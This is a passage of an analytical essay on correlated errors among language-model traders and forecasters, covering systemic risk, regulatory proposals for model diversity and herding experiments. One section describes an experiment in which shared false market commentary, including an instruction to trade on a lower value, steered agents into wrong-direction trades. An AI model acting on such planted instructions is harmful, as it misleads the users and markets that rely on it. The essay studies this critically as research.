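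The formula also implies that N correlated forecasters are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 a group of any size is equivalent to at most two independent forecasters.

### Seven models in 64 scenarios

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated ρ for trading decisions. They asked seven language models to trade in 64 scenarios, which differed in the gap between an asset's value and its price, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They call trading corrective when it responds to the gap, such as buying when the value is $120 and the price is $100. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario and fitted a straight line to measure how strongly its trades followed the gap. They then correlated the non-corrective part of the trades, which the line left unexplained,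 for all 21 pairs of models.

A single model's non-corrective part had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48. By the formula, averaging two such models lowers the variance to about 0.016, and averaging seven lowers it to about 0.012. The first few models therefore provide most of the possible reduction.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They ran regressions using each pair's average capability and whether the same company had made both models. These explained 58 per cent of the variation in correlation between pairs with MMLU-Pro and 48 per cent with the ratings. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues concluded that using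 models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated failures.

The 21 pairs are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each model appears in six of them. One erratic model can therefore lower six correlations, yet the regressions appear to treat the pairs as independent observations. Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B has the lowest score on both measures of capability. If it was in the panel and answered erratically, its six pairs could account for much of the trend. The evidence for the finding about companies is weaker still, because only three of the 21 pairs had the same maker. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, so this is true whichever seven took part.

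A noisy model also correlates weakly with every other model, because the others don't share its noise. More capable models may simply be less noisy, which would raise ρ and lower σ². The floor is the product ρσ², so it could fall even as ρ rises. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if correlation increases by more than variance falls. But they report only one floor for the whole panel, so it is unknown whether better models raise it.

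They also acknowledge that not everything in the non-corrective part is a mistake. If seven models all buy a little more when analysts are optimistic, their trades will be correlated, but all seven may be right to buy more.

### The simulated market

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market with one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. The other participants were noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and a market maker, who quotes prices. Each market contained only one kind of language model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

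The tracking error, the average gap between the price and the true value, fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, it was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap. Placing larger orders is much like having a higher update rate and, as with the drivers on the two roads, should help only until the price starts to overshoot.

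The language models were almost certain to do somewhat better than the noise traders, though, because they were given an estimate of the true value, and random trades contain no information about it. Anyone who buys below the estimate and sells above it pushes the price toward it.

In a further experiment, every agent read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary mixed good and bad news, all the models' orders still pushed the price towards the true value. In the other version, all eight pieces said that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told agents to trade on the lower figure. If the true value is 120 and the price is 100, an agent that believes this puts the value at 92 to 96 and sells when it should buy. With only language models in the market, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 for Haiku and 42 for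 Sonnet. Ross and colleagues report that the tracking error reached five to seven times its level with noise traders alone.

That is more than belief in the commentary can explain. If noise traders left the price near 100, the average error would be about 10. If the price matched the false estimate, it would be 20 to 23 per cent too low, and the average error would be about 21 to 24, a little over twice as large. So either the price fell well below the false estimate, or the baseline was something other than the noise traders.

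It is also hard to say what kind of failure this was, because the commentary included an instruction and the agents had no evidence against it. Some may have followed the instruction without believing the commentary. More importantly, Ross and colleagues did not vary whether the agents shared the commentary. If each agent had read a different false story and all the stories had argued for a lower price, the price would presumably still have fallen. An experimenter could measure the harm from sharing by telling half the agents that the value is too high and half that it is too low, then checking whether their mistakes cancel. Ross and colleagues also leave for later work how the result changes with the number of agents, which is what the variance formula is about. They ran each setting five times in the first experiment and three times with the commentary, which is enough to detect an effect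 this large but not to rank the three models.

### What mixing models could change

Each market contained one model family, so the simulation cannot show the effect of mixing families. Ross and colleagues analyze that effect mathematically in an appendix. They divide an agent's non-corrective trading into a common part shared with every agent, a family part shared with agents built on the same family of models, and an individual part.

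Having many agents averages out the individual part. Mixing families also averages out the family parts, which Ross and colleagues assume to be unrelated to one another. Mixing does nothing to the common part. With many agents spread evenly over K families, the floor is therefore

floor = (variance of the family part)/K + variance of the common part

In this made-up example, the variance of the family part is 4. The variance of the common part is 2 in normal times and 20 when everyone reads the same false commentary.

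| Number of families | Floor in normal times | Floor with shared false commentary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 20.8 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 20 |

Using five model families removes more than half of the floor in normal times, but about an eighth of it when every agent reads the same false commentary. Using a variety of models therefore helps least when the shared error comes from outside the models.

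In the simulated market, the common part in normal times came mainly from the agents' starting portfolios. All agents began with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of money or stock at similar moments whichever model they used. Giving them different portfolios or different news could lower the common part, which no rule about models can do.

The assumption that model families err independently is doubtful. Eighteen of the 21 pairs in the panel combined models from different companies, so the ρ of 0.48 was measured on an already varied group. Either the companies' models resemble one another, or all seven models reacted alike to the same scenarios. In either case, mixing families would leave much of the floor in place.

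### Errors in forecasts and exam answers

Forecasting questions provide a more direct test because their outcomes eventually become known. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 already-resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A model's error on a question is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for individual human forecasters.

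Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula above. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the formula's value for an unlimited number of forecasters with that correlation.

But 0.77 overstates how far the models share mistaken beliefs. Suppose two people forecast the same coin tosses, and each typically misses the true chance of 50 per cent by 20 points, independently of the other. Their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86, because most of each error comes from the unpredictable toss they share. That part of the correlation can't cause a stampede, since it would exist even if both people correctly said 50 per cent.

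Brier scores allow a rough correction. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, and the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084. If the crowd's score is about as good as anyone could have achieved, roughly half of the models' squared error was unavoidable, and the correlation between their avoidable mistakes would be closer to 0.5. Plainer evidence of a shared error is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

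Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of unpredictable outcomes, and each question has several wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another. According to Ross and colleagues' summary, models agreed on about 60 per cent of incorrect answers. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between related models and between accurate ones. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who buys models from two suppliers may therefore get less variety than expected.

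In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all answered the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions incorrectly. If each model had picked one of the nine wrong answers at random, the most popular one would have been chosen by about 23 per cent of the models. Its actual share ranged from about 23 to 100 per cent across the questions, with high and low shares about equally common. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, so good models may be agreeing on a correct answer that is marked wrong. This could also help explain why accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes.

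Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In a test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Comparing the vote with the best model slightly favours the single model, because nobody knows before the exam which model will do best.

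In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) compared equal and learned weights for combining forecasts from 15 models. The 94 questions came from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and were all decided after the models' training data ended. The simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always forecasting 50 per cent. Weights learned by logistic regression from 160 earlier questions lowered the score to 0.241. Larger weights tended to go to models whose errors were less like the other models' errors, and the weights were almost unrelated to accuracy. Nine models had negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

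This is some evidence that variety helps if past results show how the models' errors are related. But the correlation between weights and variety, 0.48 across 15 models, falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Some of the gain may also come from caution, because forecasts near 50 per cent limit squared errors on questions a forecaster can't answer. A formula that combines only two of the models scored 0.243, and it can't produce a forecast below 27 or above 73 per cent.

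Learned weights also do little against a stampede unless someone combines the forecasts before any agent acts on them. In a market, each agent trades on its own forecast, and no exchange can give some traders' orders a negative weight.

### Do the models' errors reach people?

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Between the end of October and the following February, the crowd's forecasts moved towards both the correct answers and the three models' later forecasts. After allowing for the movement towards the correct answers, Spiro estimated that the crowd had closed about 2 per cent of its distance from the models, with a margin of error from −3 to 7 per cent.

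The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimate. It also covered only the first few months after the launch, when few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT and the models whose forecasts Spiro used did not exist yet. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to models that were much less accurate than they were. We can therefore infer very little from the result about less skilled people who use today's models every day.

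People and models can also share errors without any recent influence. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's bias varied between subjects much as the models' bias did, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The comparison covers only five subjects, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

Retail investors, who trade with their own money, may be easier to influence. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) used 21 complete ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024 as a natural experiment. The outages lasted about 100 minutes on average. For each of 2,340 stocks, she compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. The number of retail trades fell by 6.3 per cent during outages, so some investors were evidently using ChatGPT.

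Stocks also moved together less during outages. The strongest common movement among stocks in the same industry explained 14 per cent of the variation in their returns, compared with 21 per cent at other times. Firm-specific volatility fell by 12 per cent and market-wide volatility by 27.5 per cent. One would expect this if ChatGPT gives many investors the same ideas, since shared mistakes don't cancel across stocks.

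However, the most direct measure of herding, the imbalance between retail buying and selling, did not change significantly during outages. It should have been smaller if ChatGPT pushed investors to the same side. The imbalance did become less steady. The fall in market-wide volatility also looks very large for a 6 per cent drop in retail trades. Since market-wide volatility is the same for every stock at a given moment, the thousands of stocks add little to what are really 21 comparisons.

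Cheng, Lin and Zhao also studied ChatGPT outages and found similar falls in volatility and trading costs, but drew almost the opposite conclusion. They think outages reduce trading by well-informed investors. Prices then move less because they reflect less news, and dealers can narrow their spreads because they are less likely to trade with a better-informed investor. They also found early evidence that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. According to Singapore Management University's description of the study, trading volume fell markedly only about 30 minutes into an outage, and fell more for companies with news that day. This is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to interpret news rather than to place orders.

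The two explanations imply different price movements afterwards. A price change caused by real information should last, while an overreaction should reverse. Xiaoxue He found that heavy retail selling predicted falling prices over the next 15 minutes but rising prices over the next three to five days. The reversal was weaker after selling during outages, which supports the view that ChatGPT users overreact together. But most of the differences between outages and normal times were only marginally significant, and prices did not reverse after heavy buying.

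She could not see what ChatGPT told anyone or which accounts used it, so the link between its answers and the trades is an inference. She also cites Even-Tov and colleagues (2025), who found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT raised the correlation across investors' holdings and made their portfolios more volatile. If this means that people diversified less without ChatGPT, the tool could make each investor's portfolio safer while making investors more alike.

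## Proposals to require different models

Firms are unlikely to keep their models different from one another voluntarily, because each gains from using whichever model performs best. A regulator could require different models or make similar ones more expensive to use. Either rule would have to specify what must differ between firms, how to measure it, how much similarity to allow, and who pays when firms are too similar.

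Regulators could most easily check whether firms use models from different providers, but in Ross and colleagues' trading test, models from different companies still made strongly correlated errors. Different training data or architectures might help more, but would be harder to verify. Different objectives might also help, since a pension fund and a hedge fund can react differently to the same forecast, but a regulator can hardly require a hedge fund to change its objectives.

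The cost of switching models is hard to assign because similarity is a property of pairs of funds. If ten funds use the same model, any of them could make the group more varied by switching, but each would prefer that another did, because the fund that switches pays for the new model while all ten share the benefit. A cap on similarity requires the regulator to decide which funds switch, whereas a surcharge lets the funds with the cheapest alternatives switch and the rest pay.

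Three papers propose measuring different things. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) combines the similarity of AI signals with the spread of AI and the strength of feedback. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) proposes comparing funds' positions or forecast errors. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) argues that regulators should look inside the models.

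| Proposal | What to measure | Limit | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and Chen | AI adoption × signal similarity × feedback | Similarity of 0.5, tentatively | Theorems about a model, indirect estimates, a simulation |
| Toledo and colleagues | Correlation of positions or forecast errors | Tightens as the economy weakens; no starting value | Theorems about a model, a fragile statistical test |
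| Qiu and Han | Distance between models' internal representations | A minimum distance, not yet estimated | One proved inequality; the rest is hypothesis |

### A monoculture index

Meng and Chen's index is the product of the share of institutions that use AI (φ), the similarity of their signals (ρ) and how strongly predictions change the values they forecast (β). Dividing the index by the price impact (λ′, how far an order moves the price) gives r. Extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which has the same form as the multiplier in the bank model.

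They put φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, which makes the index about 0.12. They estimate that r lies between 0.15 and 0.35, so extreme losses would be 18 to 54 per cent larger than without the feedback. They tentatively propose capping ρ at 0.5 for systemically important institutions. They also want firms with highly correlated models to hold extra capital, meaning more of their own money to absorb losses, but do not propose a rate.

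The estimates come from 99.5 million holdings that American investment managers reported quarterly between 2013 and 2024, so they can't show herding within a day. The figure for φ comes from a trend towards similar portfolios, which is what AI adoption is supposed to explain. The figure for β comes from how long prices stay away from fundamental values, which Meng and Chen acknowledge could also reflect investors learning rationally.

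The index also omits λ′, so it does not determine the multiplier. With an index of 0.12, the multiplier is 1.18 if λ′ is 0.78 and 1.54 if λ′ is 0.34. Oddly, a lower λ′ makes the multiplier larger. One would expect shared mistakes to do more damage when each order moves the price further, as happened when buy orders ran out in the flash crash. Meng and Chen define λ as the inverse of market depth, yet they describe its fall as a loss of depth. Their claim that r rises faster than adoption depends on this term.

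A regulator who adopted the ceiling of 0.5 would need to distinguish ρ from the correlation between firms' errors. In Meng and Chen's equations, an AI signal's error is ρ times a shared part plus √(1 − ρ²) times an individual part. If both parts have the same variance, the correlation between two firms' errors is ρ², so the ceiling on ρ limits that correlation to 0.25. The models in Ross and colleagues' test, with a correlation of 0.48, would exceed this limit, though they would pass if the ceiling of 0.5 applied to the correlation itself.

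Meng and Chen also simulated 500 institutions over about 20 years. The ceiling brought only a "modest improvement", perhaps because ρ started at 0.60 and the ceiling could lower it only slightly. Capping the weight that institutions gave to AI, as opposed to human judgment, at 70 per cent reduced volatility by 26 per cent. Slowing trading made matters worse, because fast traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. In a separate calculation, lowering ρ from 0.7 to 0.3 cut the multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08, but adoption also changed, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to variety.

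### A limit that tightens under stress

In Toledo and colleagues' model, many funds lend to an emerging economy after forecasting its output. As with any large group of correlated forecasters, the errors they don't share average out, leaving only the shared part. They prove that the variance in total lending caused by errors is proportional to the shared fraction. Raising this fraction from 0.2 to 0.8 doubles the typical size of the swings in lending, since √(0.8/0.2) = 2.

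The funds also bring useful information about the local economy, which steadies lending. Toledo and colleagues assume that this information gets noisier as the economy moves away from its normal state. The useful information outweighs the shared error only when the shared fraction is below a threshold, which falls as the noise grows. In their calibration, the variance of the noise is 0.05 plus 0.10 times the squared distance from normal, so the threshold is two-thirds of its normal level at a distance of 0.5 and one-third at a distance of 1.

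If the normal threshold is 0.9, it falls to 0.6 and 0.3, and funds with a shared fraction of 0.5 go from steadying the economy to destabilizing it without changing their models. The calibration doesn't include a value for the normal threshold, so supervisors could not apply the rule yet. The formula also lowers the threshold in a boom, because it squares the distance.

Toledo and colleagues tested the idea on share purchases by foreigners in 19 emerging markets from 2000 to 2024. They measured how closely each country's cross-border financial positions had moved with those of the other countries over two years, as a substitute for data on funds' models, which they did not have. This measure also reflects the behaviour of banks and people. They report that when markets were under stress, American interest rate surprises drew more money out of countries whose positions moved together.

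The result is not statistically significant when the 2008–09 crisis is excluded or when calendar years define the stress periods, and it changes sign under a stricter definition of stress. A more basic problem is that the paper describes positive surprises as interest rate cuts but reports a negative key coefficient. Taken literally, this means that unexpected rate increases bring money in, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Either the paper describes its data the wrong way round or the result contradicts the theory.

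The practical proposal does not depend on this test. Supervisors already review firms' models one at a time, and Toledo and colleagues suggest using these reviews to compare firms with each other. Supervisors would have to choose what to compare. Positions can be correlated without any shared error, as when funds all sell on genuine bad news. Comparing forecast errors avoids that problem, but unpredictable outcomes make the models look more alike than they are, as in Spiro's test.

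Enforcing a tighter limit during a crisis would make funds change models or sell assets at the worst time. Toledo and colleagues therefore want regulators to encourage variety in calm periods, when copying a successful strategy seems harmless. They also warn regulators against imposing a standard risk model, which would give every firm the same errors.

### Similar representations behind different forecasts

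Two models can produce different forecasts on most days and still miss the same risk. Suppose two funds' models reduce all market news to the price trend and trading volume. Heavy trading raises one model's forecast and lowers the other's, so their forecasts often differ. But neither model includes a bank's short-term debt, so both miss the danger when the bank's lenders stop renewing their loans.

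Qiu and Han use "representation" to mean what a model extracts from the news. In their set-up, a model turns the state of the market into a list of numbers, called features, and then weights them to produce a forecast. The distance between two models' representations is the typical difference between their features across many market states. Qiu and Han suggest giving crises extra weight when calculating this distance, because models that differ on ordinary days may be alike in the states that matter most.

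They prove that the typical difference between two forecasts is at most a constant times the difference in weights plus another constant times the distance between representations. Two models with identical features can still disagree if they weight those features differently, and the upper limit does not imply that disagreement shrinks more in a crisis.

Qiu and Han's main claim is that danger rises sharply once the average distance falls below some critical level. They designed a good test of this claim, in which two groups of simulated traders would first trade in a calm market and then face large shocks. The two groups' forecasts would be almost equally varied, but one group's representations would be more similar. If representations matter separately from forecasts, that group should do worse only after the shocks. The draft reports no results from this experiment, although its policy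 section calls the existence of a critical level a finding.

Measuring representations would also be difficult. The proposed distance compares lists of the same length, but commercial models differ in size and structure. A supervisor would also need access to the internals of models that most trading firms only rent. Comparing the models' answers to hypothetical crises would not require this access and might reveal many of the same blind spots.

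### What regulators ask for now

Official bodies have mostly asked for monitoring. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed correlated market behaviour among the risks of AI. It asked authorities to fill gaps in their data, check whether existing rules are adequate and improve their skills. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) and planned to monitor the risks.

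In December 2025 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a report by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues for its scientific committee. They listed uniform models as one concern, but mainly proposed adjusting existing tools such as capital requirements and circuit breakers.

No jurisdiction appears to require firms to use different models. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to assess how much they depend on particular technology suppliers, but its purpose is to keep services running if a supplier fails. A supplier whose service is never interrupted could still give many firms the same bad forecast. Toledo and colleagues write that current regulation does not measure model diversity.

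### Different architectures in a fund run

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared two very different types of AI investor in a simulated run on an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can redeem, or withdraw early, and receive 1 each. Each redemption forces the fund to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less for those who stay.

If nobody redeems, staying pays 2θ, where θ is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and when θ is above about 0.77, staying is best. In between, the best choice depends on how many others redeem. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and about 0.79 if all 29 others do.

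One type of investor used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error and keeps a running estimate of each choice's payoff. The other was a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which received a description of the game and reasoned about it. Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy with the same instructions.

When everyone knew θ, the Q-learning investors all redeemed if it was below about 0.56 and all stayed invested if it was above. The language models agreed when θ was very low or very high but split in between, even though they were identical. Some reasoned that everyone would settle on the better outcome and stayed, while others guarded against the worse one and redeemed. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to the instructions, which gave no reason to favour one expectation over the other.

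They then made the payoff risky without changing its average. The fund paid in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing. The language models behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning investors redeemed far too often, even when the economy was strong.

A run of defaults can teach these programs to redeem even when staying is worth more on average. Each default lowers a program's estimate of the value of staying by a tenth. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems, but five defaults in a row cut an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. Such a streak has a chance of about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. After the streak, the program rarely tries staying again, so it rarely discovers that its estimate is too low. A default also affects every program that stayed in that round, so many programs come to underestimate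 staying at the same time.

Anand and colleagues tested Q-learning programs and language models separately, so their results are only weak evidence of what mixing them would do. At θ = 0.8, staying pays more than 1 even if all 29 other investors redeem. If each type behaved as it did on its own, replacing half of the Q-learning programs with language models would roughly halve the needless redemptions. Mixing is riskier at θ = 0.6, where staying pays less than 1 if 21 investors redeem. If ten programs redeemed, staying would still be worthwhile for the other 20 investors, provided they all stayed. The language models would also have to guess how many of the other investors were Q-learning programs.

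Changing the investors' information had a large effect without any change of model. When each language model received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, all 30 adopted the same kind of rule, redeeming if the estimate was below a certain level. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. Varied data thus made the models' reasoning more alike and their collective behaviour more predictable. The Q-learning investors benefited less, since with the noisier estimates they no longer all redeemed together but redeemed more than the theory predicts.

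A rule that only counted the architectures firms use would miss these differences. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (ECB, 2026), the authors' summary of their work, suggests that financial firms find out which AI tools their customers use and that market designers consider circuit breakers. It does not propose requiring different models.

### The price of variety

The simplest objection to a mandate is that it makes some firms use worse models. If everyone uses the best model, whose error has a variance of 1, moving half the market to a second model with uncorrelated errors lowers the variance of the average error as long as the second model's variance is below 3. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to about 1.7. Variety can therefore be worth having even when the second model is clearly worse, as long as it is not much worse.

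Toledo and colleagues accept that a good common model can improve prices in normal times and that their results don't show how much of this benefit to give up. But a common model can also do harm in normal times. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm may gain by replacing its own evaluators with a more accurate shared algorithm, yet the firms' hires can be worse overall once all of them switch. An applicant whom the algorithm underrates gets no independent assessment from a second firm that uses the same ranking. The result does not carry over directly to markets, because prices form differently from hiring decisions.

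The effect of a mandate also depends on whether it applies within firms or between them. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises*, showed that banks can make themselves safer by spreading their investments and still make a joint crisis more likely, because they end up holding similar assets. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) used the term "regulator's dilemma" for this conflict between the safety of each bank and the safety of the system.

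The same could happen with models. Suppose there are five funds and five equally good models with unrelated, normally distributed errors, and a fund fails if its forecast misses in the wrong direction by more than one standard deviation of a single model's error. If each fund uses a different model, each fails 16 per cent of the time, but all five fail together only 0.01 per cent of the time. If every fund averages all five models, each fails only 1.3 per cent of the time, but they always fail together. A rule requiring each firm to use several models could therefore increase the risk of a joint failure while making every firm safer.

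The average error of the five funds is the same in both cases. A regulator who worries about prices would therefore have no reason to prefer either arrangement, but one who worries about simultaneous failures would want each fund to use a different model. An index based on correlation alone can't be used to distinguish these aims, since it goes from 0 to 1 between the two cases.

Such an index is also easy to cheat. Suppose half of each firm's forecast error variance is shared with the other firms, so the correlation is 0.5. If each firm adds independent random noise with twice the variance of the unshared part of its error, the correlation falls to 0.25 and the firms meet Meng and Chen's ceiling. Their forecasts are worse, and the shared error is as large as before. A limit on the size of the shared error, rather than its proportion of the total, would give firms no reason to do this.

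## Hiding other agents' choices: the Music Lab experiment with people and with language models

Firms that use different models can still make the same forecast if they copy each other, and copying is sometimes sensible. Suppose people choose between options A and B one after another, and each has a private clue that points to the better option 70 per cent of the time. If the first two people choose A, the next person should choose A even if her own clue favours B, because two clues outweigh one. Her choice then reveals nothing about her clue, so everyone after her is in the same position and also chooses A. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described this pattern, called an information cascade, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

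Hiding earlier choices makes the majority choice more reliable but individual choices worse. Suppose each person has a clue that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If people can see earlier choices and follow their own clue when the evidence is evenly balanced, a cascade starts as soon as one option is two choices ahead. That option has a probability of 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 per cent, of being wrong, however many people follow. If 100 people chose without seeing each other, the majority would almost certainly be right, but each person would have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

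### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the Music Lab experiment, which tested the effect of hiding a running count of downloads. It had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. They chose which of 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rated those songs and could download them. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

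There were two such experiments. In one, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, they appeared in a single column, sorted by downloads in the worlds that showed download counts.

The independent group shows the counterfactual outcome, which nobody could observe for the trading halts of March 2020. The eight worlds show how much outcomes can vary from the same starting point. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in every world with counts than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger when the songs were ranked. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result.

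The comparison between hidden and visible counts is randomised, so the counts caused the difference. The extra effect of ranking is less certain, because the estimate comes from comparing two separate experiments that also used different layouts.

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a later experiment with 12,207 people, which showed participants the songs' popularity in reverse, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the most appealing songs eventually recovered, so a strong enough preference can overcome a misleading count.

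### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models. It used 48 newly generated songs, so the models could not have learned in training which ones were popular. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and favourite genres. It saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

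For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing any counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the titles in random order. In another eight worlds of 720, agents also saw the counts, but the titles were ranked by them. No agent could recommend a song it had not picked, so popularity could help a song both by leading more agents to read it and by making them judge it more favourably.

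Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world departed from independent judgment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p/q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in the world with counts, and q is its share in the independent world. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level when counts were visible, and about four times the human level when songs were also ranked.

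These multiples make the differences look larger than they are, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in recommendations. If two songs would otherwise get half the recommendations each, a shift to 60 and 40 per cent gives a divergence of 0.020. A shift to 80 and 20 per cent is three times as large but gives a divergence of 0.193, almost ten times as high. On the simpler measure of how much a song's share varied between worlds, models without built-in reasoning were a little over twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people.

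The gap between people and models was smaller when songs were ranked, mainly because ranking affected people more than models. People strongly preferred songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, whereas most models barely did. Some of the human herding in ranked lists may therefore have come from a habit of starting at the top.

The next table shows how well quality and early choices predicted a song's success. The "quality" columns give the correlation between a song's share in the worlds with counts and its share in the independent world. The "early choices" columns give the correlation between a song's share among the first 30 agents in a world and its share among all later agents in that world.

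| Population | Counts shown: quality | Counts shown: early choices | Ranked: quality | Ranked: early choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Early choices partly predict later ones because agents built on one model have similar tastes. Even without counts, the models' recommendations were far more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads. But similar tastes can't explain why quality had so little effect on the recommendations of models without reasoning. In the extreme case, Gemma 3 4B with ranked songs, the last 690 agents' recommendations had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 and 0.12 with quality.

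Human cascades tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads matched the independent ranking better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. With language models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when songs were ranked. Models like GPT-5, whose choices already matched their independent rankings closely, had less to correct. Hashemi and colleagues note that corrections might have appeared in longer runs.

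More capable models tended to herd less. With ranked songs, the rank correlation between a model's divergence and its score on a general capability index was −0.85. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B's, the least capable model's, was more than eight times as large. With unranked counts, the correlation was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. Less copying does not make errors independent, though, since the more capable models in Ross and colleagues' trading test made mistakes that were more similar to one another.

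Hashemi and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference between people and models to the models. Their agents read lyrics instead of listening to music, made recommendations instead of downloading songs, and had to pick exactly four. Each population consisted of copies of a single model, so the results may not apply to mixed groups. The task also had no correct answer, so a divergence from independent judgment was not necessarily an error. An agent that has seen only titles has good reason to use the counts to choose what to read.

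One of their checks suggests that having agents examine more of the evidence themselves is another stabilizer. When agents picked 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability both fell, apparently because the agents depended less on the count.

### Traders that ignored each other

Language models did almost the opposite in the laboratory market of Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). The study repeated, with language models, an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) ran with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders acted in turn, and each could see all earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70 per cent of the time.

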